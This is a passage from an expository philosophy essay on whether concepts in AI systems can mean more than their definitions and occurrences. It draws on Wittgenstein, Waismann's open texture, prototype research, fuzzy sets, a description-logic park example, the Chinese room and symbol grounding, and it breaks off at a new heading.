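# Can a Concept in an AI System Mean More Than Its Definition and Its Occurrences?

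## What it would mean for content to exceed definitions and occurrences

A concept is whatever a person or system uses to sort things into a kind and reason about that kind. Someone with the concept of a bird can tell birds from bats and will expect an unfamiliar bird to lay eggs. Computer programs also sort things and draw conclusions, using either a finite rule that a programmer wrote or a finite set of numbers that training produced. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine's concept means only what that rule or those numbers contain, or whether it can mean more, as human concepts seem to.

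A ferry company's booking program contains the rule that a vehicle is anything with wheels and an engine. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, contains no such rule, but it has processed the word "vehicle" a million times in sentences about traffic, tax, insurance and war. When a customer asks both whether a horse-drawn carriage is a vehicle, the program answers no, because the carriage has no engine. The model also gives an answer, although nobody ever gave it a test for being a vehicle. Does "vehicle" mean anything beyond the rule in the program, or beyond the traces of those sentences in the model? If the program is mistaken about the carriage, its concept must be about something that the rule fails to capture. If it cannot be mistaken, "vehicle" in that program means only "has wheels and an engine".

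### The basic vocabulary

The content of a symbol or an internal state is what it is about, together with how it presents that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) illustrates the role of presentation with "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair", two names for the same man. The names present him differently, so a reader can learn something from "George Orwell is Eric Blair" but not from "George Orwell is George Orwell".

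The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. The extension of "vehicle" includes every lorry and perhaps every pram. A definition is a finite statement of the conditions under which a concept applies, which a person can write down or a system can store. The standard example defines "bachelor" as an unmarried man. Being unmarried and being a man are each necessary, and together they are sufficient. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, such conditions must fit the extension in all possible worlds, not only the actual one. A complete list of today's bachelors would therefore not define the concept, even though it would have the right members.

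An occurrence is one use of a symbol, or one activation of an internal state, during training or operation. If a catalogue prints "chair" five times, it contains one word with five occurrences. (Philosophers usually call these "tokens", but engineers use that word for the pieces into which a language model cuts its text.)

The item that carries a content is called its vehicle. Words on a page are vehicles in this sense, and so are data packets in a cable, a comparison from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. There is dispute about what the vehicles are in a language model. In *Intro to the Symposium*, a blog post about a journal's special issue on representation, Sprevak and Fallon report the philosopher Fintan Mallory's view that no single component qualifies, whether it is a neuron, a pattern of activation or a region in the space of possible activations.

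Derived content is content that a state has only because people interpret it that way. A red traffic light, for example, means "stop" by convention. Intrinsic content doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A common candidate is a nerve state in a frog that is triggered by passing flies. It seems to be about flies, though nobody interprets it. Suppose that bees sometimes trigger it too. Either the frog is then mistaken, or the state was about "fly or bee" all along and the frog is never mistaken. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat the capacity for error as what separates a representation from a mere effect. The examples of the ferry program and the carriage raised the same issue.

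A state's content can be intrinsic and still depend on things outside the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that certain language models have states with intrinsic content, and they base this on the causal history that connects those states to the world.

Writers also disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, and some of the options would decide the question about machines in advance. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use the word for internal representations, and logicians for sets of real and possible objects. Other philosophers take concepts to be abstract meanings. Christopher Peacocke argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire. In that sense, a concept trivially exceeds its occurrences, since it may have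 none. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves "concept" for elements of deliberate conscious thought, so a machine without conscious thought would have no concepts. Animal researchers often use the word more loosely and ask whether behaviour generalises across a category. The sense in which a concept is whatever a system uses to sort and to reason is close to theirs, and it leaves open both whether machines have concepts and whether those concepts exceed their occurrences.

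### Rule-based programs and trained networks

A rule-based program manipulates symbols by following explicit instructions. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, took typed English commands about a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. Winograd tied words such as "red", "block" and "move" to features of the simulated objects and actions, and wrote rules for parsing sentences, inferring new facts and changing the scene. One axiom ruled out two blocks in the same place, so the program could discard any reading of a sentence that put them there. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that the symbols and rules in such a system are easy to interpret because a programmer gave them their interpretation. For example, the code shows how SHRDLU handles "block".

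A trained network consists of layers of simple connected units, and no line of its code defines a concept. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome on. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are called activations. In ordinary use, the activations change with every input while the weights stay the same.

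Language models are networks of this sort that process text. They first cut the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words such as "-ing", and convert each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a position in a space with many dimensions. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention then adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, in proportion to their relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model has to connect "it" with "class". Attention also lets "vehicle" start with the same vector in a parking notice and in an essay on painting ("oil was his favourite vehicle") but end with quite different ones.

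The weights come from training. For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. After "To be or not to", "be" should get a high probability. The procedure repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. Nobody tells the network what a vehicle is, but tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors close together, so "lorry" should lie nearer to "van" than to "sonnet". Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which turns a system that could only continue texts into a usable chatbot.

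The million sentences about vehicles in the model's training data remain as an effect on its weights, not as stored text that it looks up, although Millière and Buckner note that models do memorise some passages word for word. They also warn against assuming that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. They call this the redescription fallacy, which is to treat the goal a system was trained on as a full account of what the system does.

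### Three claims

Someone who holds that a machine's concept goes beyond what the machine stores may have any of three claims in mind.

*Content exceeds the stated definition.* The system uses the concept in ways that aren't covered by any rule or label someone has written for it. This is trivially true of a language model in one respect, since nobody wrote a rule for its concept "vehicle". The claim is more substantial when it concerns labels that people attach afterwards. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of activations that lorries and buses set off, name it "vehicle", and then discover that wheelchairs and rafts set it off too.

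*Content exceeds the occurrences* if it settles cases that have never come up. The concept of a prime number does this if any concept does, because it determines which numbers are prime even among those nobody has ever written down. "Vehicle" is less clear. In 1931 the United States Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had taken a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and held that the federal law against motor vehicle theft did not apply to aircraft. On one reading, the Court reported what "vehicle" in that law already meant, so the content had settled the case. On another, the meaning had left the case open and the Court made a decision about it. Philosophers speak of open texture when existing rules do not decide an unforeseen case.

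*Content exceeds everything internal.* Semantic externalism holds that content depends partly on the world or on a community. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, two thinkers who are internally identical think about different liquids because the liquids in their rivers and drinking glasses differ.

Each of these can be true while the other two are false. We can see this in a simplified version of the ferry company's program, where a clerk types in a code such as M-17 and the program returns "vehicle", "not a vehicle" or "no ruling".

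Suppose a program classifies codes that stand for nothing outside the computer. Its manual defines a vehicle as any code that begins with M, but the program actually consults a list of two hundred codes that clerks have typed in before. The list marks T-4 and S-9 as vehicles, along with many of the M codes, and the program returns "no ruling" for any code not on the list. The program's use of "vehicle" goes beyond the written definition, but it doesn't extend to new codes, and nothing outside the machine affects what the word means in it. A programmer could correct the manual by printing the list. Showing that a concept exceeds the definition somebody happens to have written is therefore a weak result. The claim that no finite definition could capture the concept is much stronger and needs a separate argument.

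If we delete the list and have the program apply the manual's rule, it classifies M-88213 as a vehicle, even though no clerk has ever typed that code. The content now exceeds the occurrences. However, the written rule covers everything the program does with the codes, and the codes are still only strings of characters.

For the remaining claim, suppose port staff paint twelve codes on twelve machines. The manual lists only those twelve codes, the program follows the list exactly and returns "no ruling" on everything else, and all twelve machines have already come through the gate. The code M-7 is now about something outside the computer, say a fire engine. Another port runs an identical copy of the program in an identical state, but staff there have painted M-7 on a bus, so the code is about different things in the two programs. Yet neither program's use of the codes goes beyond its manual,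 and both would return "no ruling" on a thirteenth machine.

M-7 has derived content, since it is about the fire engine only because of what the staff painted and how they read it. So an argument that a machine's content depends on the outside world does not show that the content is intrinsic. The claims also call for different evidence. If a language model sorts newly invented machines as people would, that supports the view that its concept goes beyond past occurrences, but it does not settle whether the model's states refer to machines in the world or only to patterns in text. Even if a sound argument showed that they refer to real machines, we still would not know how well the model will sort the next one.

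### Content, understanding and consciousness

The word "meaning" is also ambiguous. In a blog post that shares its title with their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it can refer to mental content, to what a speaker means, or to what a word conventionally means, among other things. Suppose a woman looks at her neighbour's rusting van and says "Fine vehicle". She means that it is a wreck, although her words conventionally mean nearly the opposite, and her thought about the van had its content before she spoke. A chatbot's sentence may have the conventional meaning of its English words even though no speaker meant anything by it, so fluent output alone does not show whether any state inside the model is about vans.

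In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. In their 2023 paper, they allow that states connected to the world may be a crucial step towards understanding, but think such states are probably not enough. Human memory is a parallel case for consciousness, since a sleeping person's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is still about Paris, whether or not she is conscious of anything.

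*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that separating content from understanding makes it unclear why content matters. If a connection to the world is no evidence of understanding, the models might succeed just as well without it. The best answer is that claims about content help explain how a system behaves. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a good theory of content should explain how a system can be in error and help predict what happens when someone intervenes on its internal states. Researchers can test such claims, and find them false, without deciding whether the model understands anything.

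A reader named Wolfgang Stegemann objected to the whole approach in a comment under the post. He argued that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more causal complexity changes nothing in principle. The approach is compatible with that point about understanding. But Stegemann also makes a claim about meaning, which someone could reject while agreeing that a language model understands nothing. He holds that meaning enters a machine only from outside, through the people who write the training texts, set the targets and interpret the results, which would make all machine content derived. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues instead that a language model's states can be about the world independently of the meaning that human interpreters project onto them.

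## Why human concepts resist definition

For most of its history, Western philosophy assumed that a definition could fully capture a human concept, whereas comparisons between machines and people often take for granted that it can't. *Vagueness and Family Resemblance* (Ben-Yami, 2015) traces the demand for definitions back to Socrates. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what virtue is, and Meno lists one virtue for a man who runs the state, another for a woman who runs a household, and others for the young, the old, the free and the enslaved. Socrates replies that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. He wanted the feature that all virtues share and that makes them virtues.

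On the classical view, to have a concept is to have a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the view is attractive because the same conditions would explain several things at once. A child would learn "bachelor" by combining "unmarried" and "man", she would recognise bachelors by checking for both, and the word would apply to exactly the people who meet both conditions. Courts deliberately use definitions of this kind. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, the psychologist Hampton (2024) recalls serving on a London jury that had to be sure of three things before it could convict someone of receiving stolen goods: the accused had the goods, somebody had stolen them, and the accused knew they were stolen.

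Outside law and mathematics, few definitions survive scrutiny. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, someone reads the time off a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right. She has good reason for her true belief, yet most of us would deny that she knows the time. Philosophers have since written dozens of papers without agreeing on how to repair the definition. Ordinary nouns are almost as hard to define. For his doctoral research, Hampton interviewed people in depth about the definitions of eight category words. Only half of the words had features that could serve as a necessary rule for membership, and the people he interviewed could not identify those features.

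A defender of the classical view can answer that definitions exist but are hard to find. Perhaps we follow a definition without being able to state it, as we follow the grammar of our first language.

### Games and family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) attacked the assumption that all the things a word applies to must share a common feature. He told his readers to look at the things we call games. Card games have much in common with board games, but they lack some features of board games and have others of their own. Most ball games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall can't win or lose. Patience has no competitors. Chess and tennis take very different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein saw no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities, like those in a family where some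 members share a build and others a way of walking. He compared the concept to a thread, which holds because its fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs its whole length.

One could try to rescue the definition by joining the features with "or", so that a game is anything that has winners, or amuses people, or takes skill, and so on. Wittgenstein dismissed this as playing with words. It also presupposes the concept, since whoever compiles the list must already know which activities are games.

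But failing to see a common feature does not prove that there is none. Ben-Yami replies that the argument doesn't need such a proof. We call things games without relying on a feature common to them all, so even if somebody discovered one, it would not have guided our use of the word. Another objection is that too many things resemble games. War has winners, losers, skill and strategy, yet it isn't a game. Ben-Yami answers that we learn "game" and "war" as contrasting words, and the contrast sets a boundary, if a blurred one. This seems right, but it means that resemblance to known games is not enough by itself to determine what counts as a game.

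Wittgenstein disagreed with the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a concept must have a sharp boundary, just as an area must have a boundary. Wittgenstein gave the example of someone pointing and saying "Stand roughly there". The listener knows where to stand even though the speaker hasn't drawn a line on the ground.

### Four phenomena that are easy to confuse

Several different things can make a word hard to define, and "vehicle" has all of them.

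Suppose a row of pedal cars starts with a toddler's toy and ends with a small electric car, with each car a little larger and faster than the one before. Some cars in the row will be borderline cases, where we have reasons to say "vehicle" and reasons not to, and neither set of reasons is decisive. Concepts with such borderline cases are called vague. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the ancient Greeks already knew this puzzle from heaps of grain. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain.

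Typicality is the degree to which people judge an item a good example of its category. An item can be a poor example without being a doubtful member. A hearse, for instance, is certainly a vehicle, but few people would offer it as an example of one.

"Vehicle" also has several related senses, a feature linguists call polysemy. It can mean a car, the oil that carries a painter's pigment, or the symbol that carries a content, and the meaning is usually clear from context. Family resemblance differs from polysemy because "game" has the same sense whether we apply it to chess or football. As Ben-Yami observes, we can divide games into board games and ball games without showing that the word is ambiguous, just as we can divide whole numbers into odd and even.

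Now suppose that engineers build a booth that takes a passenger apart in Leeds and assembles her in Madrid. The booth gets people from one place to another, but it never moves and nobody travels in it. Until now, the things that took people to places also went there, or at least moved, so speakers never had to decide which of these features makes something a vehicle. Our use of the word "vehicle" therefore doesn't settle whether the booth is one. This is open texture, and it arises even though the booth isn't halfway along any scale between a vehicle and something else.

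### Why open texture survives every ruling

Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who had worked with Wittgenstein, introduced open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies.

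Waismann's first example was a cat next door. Suppose we see the cat, and can stroke it and make it purr, but it later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and our earlier use of "cat" does not determine which. Another of his examples was gold, which scientists of his time could identify by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. Suppose somebody found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann admitted that such things do not happen, but said that they might.

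Waismann insisted that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. We know that "tall" depends on height, so Shapiro and Roberts suggest that we could remove the borderline cases by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Suppose a committee did the same for "vehicle" and ruled on every case disputed so far. Each ruling would have to pick out its cases by some feature, such as speed, length or the presence of an engine. The committee could only mention features it had thought of, and a new object might differ from all earlier ones in some other feature. The rulings would also contain words such as "engine" and "carry", which have open texture themselves. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2023) quotes Waismann's conclusion that refining an idea goes on "without ever reaching a final stage".

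The committee could add that anything not on its list is not a vehicle, and that would give a verdict on the booth. But someone would still have to decide whether the booth fits a description on the list, and the committee would have replaced our concept with a stricter one. Wittgenstein wrote that if someone drew a sharp boundary around "game", he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. Lawyers know the problem from H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, and it also arises in programs that apply legal rules.

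When such a case does arise, speakers find ways to handle it. The word "mother" worked well while the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who gave birth. Now they may be two people, so we speak of genetic and gestational mothers. Shapiro and Roberts note that the community may also decide the case, or the word may acquire two senses. Open texture can turn into polysemy in this way.

Many philosophers would object that gold is a bad example. Chemists now define it by its atomic number, so a sample whose atoms have 79 protons is gold, whatever it radiates. On the view of Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, we use "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of familiar samples, and we leave it to science to discover that nature. The meaning of "gold" would then determine whether Waismann's substance is gold, even before anyone came across it. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor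 reject the metaphysics behind this view, but they doubt that it eliminates open texture. The view applies only to possible worlds that are enough like ours, and it is unclear what makes a word a name for a natural kind. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, but it does not follow that the biologists' purposes fix the meaning for everyone. The objection also doesn't help with "vehicle" or "chair", since no science studies an underlying nature that all vehicles or all chairs share.

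*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises a different objection, that Waismann fails to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. He invites this confusion by starting his cat example with the question of whether I can be certain that a cat is there. If the animal might be a clever toy, there is a fact I don't know. Open texture requires a case in which I know all the relevant facts and still have no answer to whether the word "cat" applies.

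Waismann exempted mathematics. A rule generates the natural numbers one after another, so nothing unforeseen can turn up among them. "Prime number" is safe for the same reason, but "number" is less safe. Ben-Yami argues that when mathematicians invented complex numbers, the existing use of "number" didn't cover them, even as borderline cases, and mathematicians extended it. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, gives "same size" as another example. One old principle is that a whole is larger than any of its parts, and another is that two collections are the same size if their members pair off one to one. The principles agree for finite collections. But the even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, and they also pair off with them (2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3), so the principles conflict and mathematicians had to choose between them.

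### Experiments on categories

Psychologists took up these ideas in the 1960s and 1970s. In an early experiment, which Hampton describes, Michael Posner and Steven Keele chose two random patterns of nine dots as prototypes and sorted other patterns into two classes according to which prototype each was closer to. People learned the classes without much trouble. Later they also classified the two prototypes easily, even if they had never seen them during training. They had learned something general from particular cases without being given a definition.

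Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis applied the idea to everyday categories such as furniture and fruit. Their paper *Family Resemblances* (1975) reported six experiments on why people see some members of a category as better examples than others. In two of them, participants listed the attributes of items that others had already rated for typicality. The researchers then measured how widely each item shared its attributes with other members of its category.

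A made-up example with a chair, a table, a sofa, a bookcase and a rug shows how such a score works. Each attribute counts one point for every item that has it. All five items are found indoors, three have legs, three are wooden, two have a seat and two are soft. The chair is an indoor, wooden thing with legs and a seat, so it scores 5 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 13. The rug is an indoor, soft thing, so it scores 5 + 2 = 7. Rosch and Mervis found high positive correlations between such scores and typicality. Familiarity does not explain the pattern well. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that people may see rugs as often as tables and still find tables far more typical as furniture.

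These results suggested the prototype theory, on which a concept consists of features that its members tend to have, and something belongs if it has enough of them. The theory also explains why people are faster to agree that apples are fruit than that plums are: an apple shares more features with the prototype. (Researchers have since run typicality tests on language models too.)

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked participants to judge whether items belonged to categories, then to judge them again in a later session. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, people disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

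Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed in 1983 that typicality alone could not support that conclusion. They asked people to rate examples of concepts that have exact definitions, such as "odd number", and found the same graded ratings. People rated 3 as a better odd number than 447, although both leave a remainder of one when divided by two. So a category with good and bad examples can still have a sharp boundary. Ben-Yami goes further and concludes that Rosch's ratings did not test Wittgenstein's idea. To find out whether a concept rests on family resemblance, we should look at how people explain it. We explain "even number" with a rule and "game" with examples, regardless of how people rate the examples.

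This criticism doesn't affect the changed answers about bookends, because they concern membership, not typicality. A critic might still say that furniture has a sharp boundary and that people just don't know where it is. In a later experiment, Hampton and colleagues let people separate clear members and clear non-members from uncertain cases. If the uncertain cases form a definite region, this should make people's answers more consistent. It did so for true-or-false questions of general knowledge, but not for categories, where the line between "clear" and "unclear" was just as unstable as the line between "in" and "out". Vagueness therefore doesn't behave like ordinary ignorance of a fact. Someone who believes in hidden boundaries could reply that we are just as ignorant of where the clear cases end, and the experiment can't rule that out.

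Similarity to a prototype does not fully explain how people use categories, either. Hampton found that people rated whales higher for how typical they are of fish than for whether they belong to the category, and did the reverse for seahorses. Apparently people defer to biology when deciding what is a fish and rely on resemblance when judging how typical it is. Even children say that a dog remains a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. With buildings, however, people steadily gave up one label for the other as Hampton and colleagues changed a description step by step from a church to an art gallery. The same people found it hard to accept an animal with features of two species as either one.

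### Fuzzy sets and the pet fish

If membership comes in degrees, we need a way to calculate with them. Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, proposed one in 1965. In an ordinary set, each object is either in or out. In a fuzzy set, each object has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose we give the set of tall men a membership of 0 at 1.70 metres and 1 at 1.90 metres, with a straight line in between:

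μ(h) = (h − 1.70) / 0.20

A man of 1.835 metres then belongs to degree 0.135 / 0.20 = 0.675. This is not a probability, since we know his height exactly. Zadeh also gave rules for combining sets. The degree for "not" is 1 minus the original degree. The degree for "and" is the smaller of the two degrees, and for "or" it is the larger.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that these rules fail to explain how prototypes combine. A goldfish, for example, might score 0.5 as a pet, because it is a weaker example than a dog, and 0.6 as a fish, because it is not an especially typical one. The rule for "and" then makes it a pet fish to degree 0.5, but a goldfish is about as good an example of a pet fish as there is. Choosing different numbers doesn't help, because under this rule nothing can be a better example of a pet fish than of a pet. The rules also make our man of 1.835 metres "tall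 and not tall" to degree 0.325, although a contradiction should presumably get 0.

Hampton's experiments show people breaking such rules. When he asked whether a lift is a vehicle, 54% agreed. When he asked another group whether it is a machine that is also a vehicle, 82% agreed, although any machine that is also a vehicle must be a vehicle. Eighty per cent counted a desk lamp as furniture, so at most about 20% should call it a household appliance that is not furniture. In a different group, 74% did. Only 10% thought a mushroom was a vegetable and nobody thought it was a fruit, yet half agreed that it was a fruit or a vegetable. These answers violate ordinary logic, and if we treat the percentages as degrees of membership, they violate Zadeh's rules too.

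Hampton thinks that prototype theory can explain this. On this account, people merge the features of the two concepts and drop those that clash, rather than working out where two sets overlap. A pet fish therefore has gills and an owner, but isn't cuddly and doesn't live in the sea. A goldfish fits this merged description better than it fits either of the originals. Critics have raised harder cases. The typical pet fish is brightly coloured, but typical pets and typical fish are not, so some of the description must come from elsewhere, perhaps from having seen pet fish. And "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" has no prototype, though we understand the phrase at once.

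According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the concept of a fish is about fish because of how it is connected to fish in the world, and it has no parts that make up its meaning. This view of concepts is known as atomism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the approach to Kripke's work on names. Suppose the only thing you believe about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, but he actually stole the proof from a man named Schmitt. When you say "Gödel", you still mean Gödel, and your belief about him is false. If your description fixed the name's meaning, you would mean Schmitt.

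The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept, which refers to things, from the information that a person stores with it and uses to sort and reason. Atomists accept the typicality results but take them to be about this information, which is what psychologists mostly study. Atomists still have to explain which connection with the world gives a concept its content, and that is much harder for "vehicle" or "game" than for "Gödel".

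### Where the surplus might lie

Philosophers and psychologists now largely agree that people use words in ways that go beyond the definitions they can give, but they disagree about where the rest of the meaning is.

According to Hampton's version of prototype theory, a person stores a set of features with different weights and applies a word when an object matches them well enough. She can't report the weights, so the definitions she offers are poor, but the weights are finite and in her head. Human concepts would then go beyond their stated definitions, but not beyond what is in the mind.

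Wittgenstein looked to practice. He asked whether his knowledge of what a game is wasn't completely expressed in the explanations he could give: describing examples, constructing others by analogy, and saying what he would hardly call a game. There need be no hidden store behind this, and we don't know the exact boundary of "game" because nobody has drawn one. (Whether past practice settles even an ordinary new case is a further problem.)

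For Putnam and Fodor, the part of a concept's meaning that its definition leaves out depends on the world outside the thinker's head. A man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh muscle is mistaken, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. To be mistaken about arthritis, he must be thinking about the same disease as his doctor, even though the information in his head doesn't correctly identify it.

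These views have different implications for Waismann's strange gold. If the meaning of "gold" lies in stored features, people will classify the substance by how well it matches them, and they may hesitate or change their minds. If the meaning lies in speakers' practice, there may be no right answer until they settle on one. If it lies in the nature of the metal, the substance either was gold all along or never was, even if every chemist got it wrong.

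## How a rule-based program fixes the meaning of a symbol

Unlike with a person, we can read everything a rule-based program has stored about vehicles, because someone typed it all in. Critics of early AI argued that a symbol in such a program means only what the rules specify, and that any other meaning it seems to have comes from the people who read the screen.

### A program for a park

Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park and wants a program to apply the ban. The programmer uses a description logic, a type of formal language for writing definitions that a computer can reason with. Her knowledge base, the store of statements the program draws conclusions from, starts with four general ones.

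| Statement | In English |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ≡ Machine ⊓ ∃hasPart.Motor ⊓ ∃carries.Person | A vehicle is exactly a machine that has a motor as a part and carries a person |
| ElectricMotor ⊑ Motor | Every electric motor is a motor |
| DieselEngine ⊑ Motor | Every diesel engine is a motor |
| Vehicle ⊑ Banned | Every vehicle is banned |

She then enters some facts. A mobility scooter is a machine, has a part *m* that is an electric motor, and carries Ada, who is a person. An old tank, which the town has mounted on a plinth as a war memorial, is a machine and has a part *e* that is a diesel engine.

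The program infers that the scooter has a motor as a part, because *m* is an electric motor and every electric motor is a motor. The scooter is also a machine and carries a person, so it meets all three conditions in the definition of a vehicle. Every vehicle is banned, so the program infers that the scooter is banned, although most park keepers would let Ada in.

The program derives only that the tank is a machine with a motor. The knowledge base doesn't specify whether the tank carries anyone, and description logics treat a missing fact as unknown, not as false. The statements could all be true whether or not somebody is in the tank, so the program doesn't conclude that it is a vehicle or that it isn't. If the programmer adds that the tank carries nobody, the program derives that it is not a vehicle. It still doesn't derive that the tank may stay, because the rules ban vehicles but don't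 permit anything else.

The program gave no answer about the tank only because it was missing a fact, and the new fact decided the matter, so this was not a case of open texture. But if children climb onto the turret, whoever types in the facts has to decide whether the tank now carries them. The definition doesn't settle this, because "carries" has no definition of its own.

### Renaming the symbol

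Now replace "Vehicle" with "G0042" wherever it occurs. The definition becomes

G0042 ≡ Machine ⊓ ∃hasPart.Motor ⊓ ∃carries.Person

and the ban becomes G0042 ⊑ Banned. The program goes through the same steps as before and concludes that the scooter is a G0042 and is banned. About the tank it concludes as much as it did before.

This holds for any knowledge base and any new name that isn't already in use. Let K be the knowledge base, φ a possible conclusion, and ρ the replacement of names. Then

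K ⊨ φ if and only if ρ(K) ⊨ ρ(φ)

where K ⊨ φ means that φ is true under every interpretation that makes all of K true. An interpretation assigns a set of objects to each concept name. Take any interpretation of the old knowledge base and give G0042 the set that "Vehicle" had. Every old sentence then has the same truth value as its renamed counterpart, so a conclusion can't follow from one version without following from the other.

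We can also delete the symbol. The definition states exactly which things are vehicles, so the programmer can write the ban as "every machine that has a motor and carries a person is banned". The scooter is still banned, because "vehicle" was only an abbreviation for the definition.

In a 1976 paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott recommended that his colleagues replace the suggestive names in their programs with arbitrary ones. *Truly Part of You*, an essay that retells his argument, gives the example of a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program stores that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". He called names like STATE-OF-MIND wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he complains that a researcher who names his program's main loop UNDERSTAND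 is "merely begging the question" and may mislead himself most of all. Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, adds that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes.

The critics claim that, inside the program, a symbol's meaning comes only from its definition and its occurrences in other rules and facts. If "Vehicle" means anything more, a reader who knows English has added it.

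People who build such systems describe them in much the same way, but don't mean it as a criticism. *Humans' View of Semantics*, a section of a textbook on AI, sets out four steps. A designer chooses a part of the world to represent, decides what each symbol will stand for in it, tells the computer which statements are true, and then asks questions. The first two steps happen in the designer's head, and the computer receives nothing until the third. The textbook calls the designer's choice of meanings the "intended interpretation", and it lets her read "the scooter is banned" as a claim about a real scooter. She should document it so that other people can also read the answers correctly. In this report's terms, the symbols have derived content.

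The renaming test shows that a symbol's name adds nothing to what the program can do, but the critics needed further arguments to show that the symbol has no content of its own. A nerve cell that responds to vehicles has no English label, and if a surgeon wrote "G0042" on it, the owner's thoughts would stay the same.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters. He matches their shapes against the book and follows its rules to choose which strings to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the strings he receives are questions. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he didn't have in the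 room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, as a processor is only one part of a computer, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, since the memorised rules might give rise to a second mind in his head that does understand Chinese. Searle found this absurd, but his reaction is weak evidence because the rule book would have to be larger than any library.

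The dispute over Searle's Chinese room is about understanding. For a symbol's content, the more relevant point is that the rule book relates shapes only to other shapes. The characters mean something because Chinese readers outside the room share conventions about them, but neither Searle nor his rules have any contact with what the characters stand for.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to a system itself, when the system relates them only to other symbols and the interpretation is in our heads. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher them, as archaeologists have deciphered ancient scripts, by using what she knows about the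 world and about languages. Someone with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string of characters to the next.

The park program is a very short dictionary of this kind. It defines "Vehicle" using "Machine", "Motor", "carries" and "Person", but it doesn't define those four. If we rename them all too, a stranger could read the definition as describing films that contain a song and star an Australian.

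Harnad proposed that a machine's symbols could be meaningful if the machine learned to sort its sensor input into categories and attached its basic symbols to those categories. Other symbols could then get their meaning from definitions that use the basic ones. For example, if a system can recognise horses and stripes, the description "a horse with stripes" gives it a meaningful symbol for zebras before it has encountered a zebra. In the same way, "Vehicle" would be connected to the world if the terms in its definition were.

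### Symbols that designate

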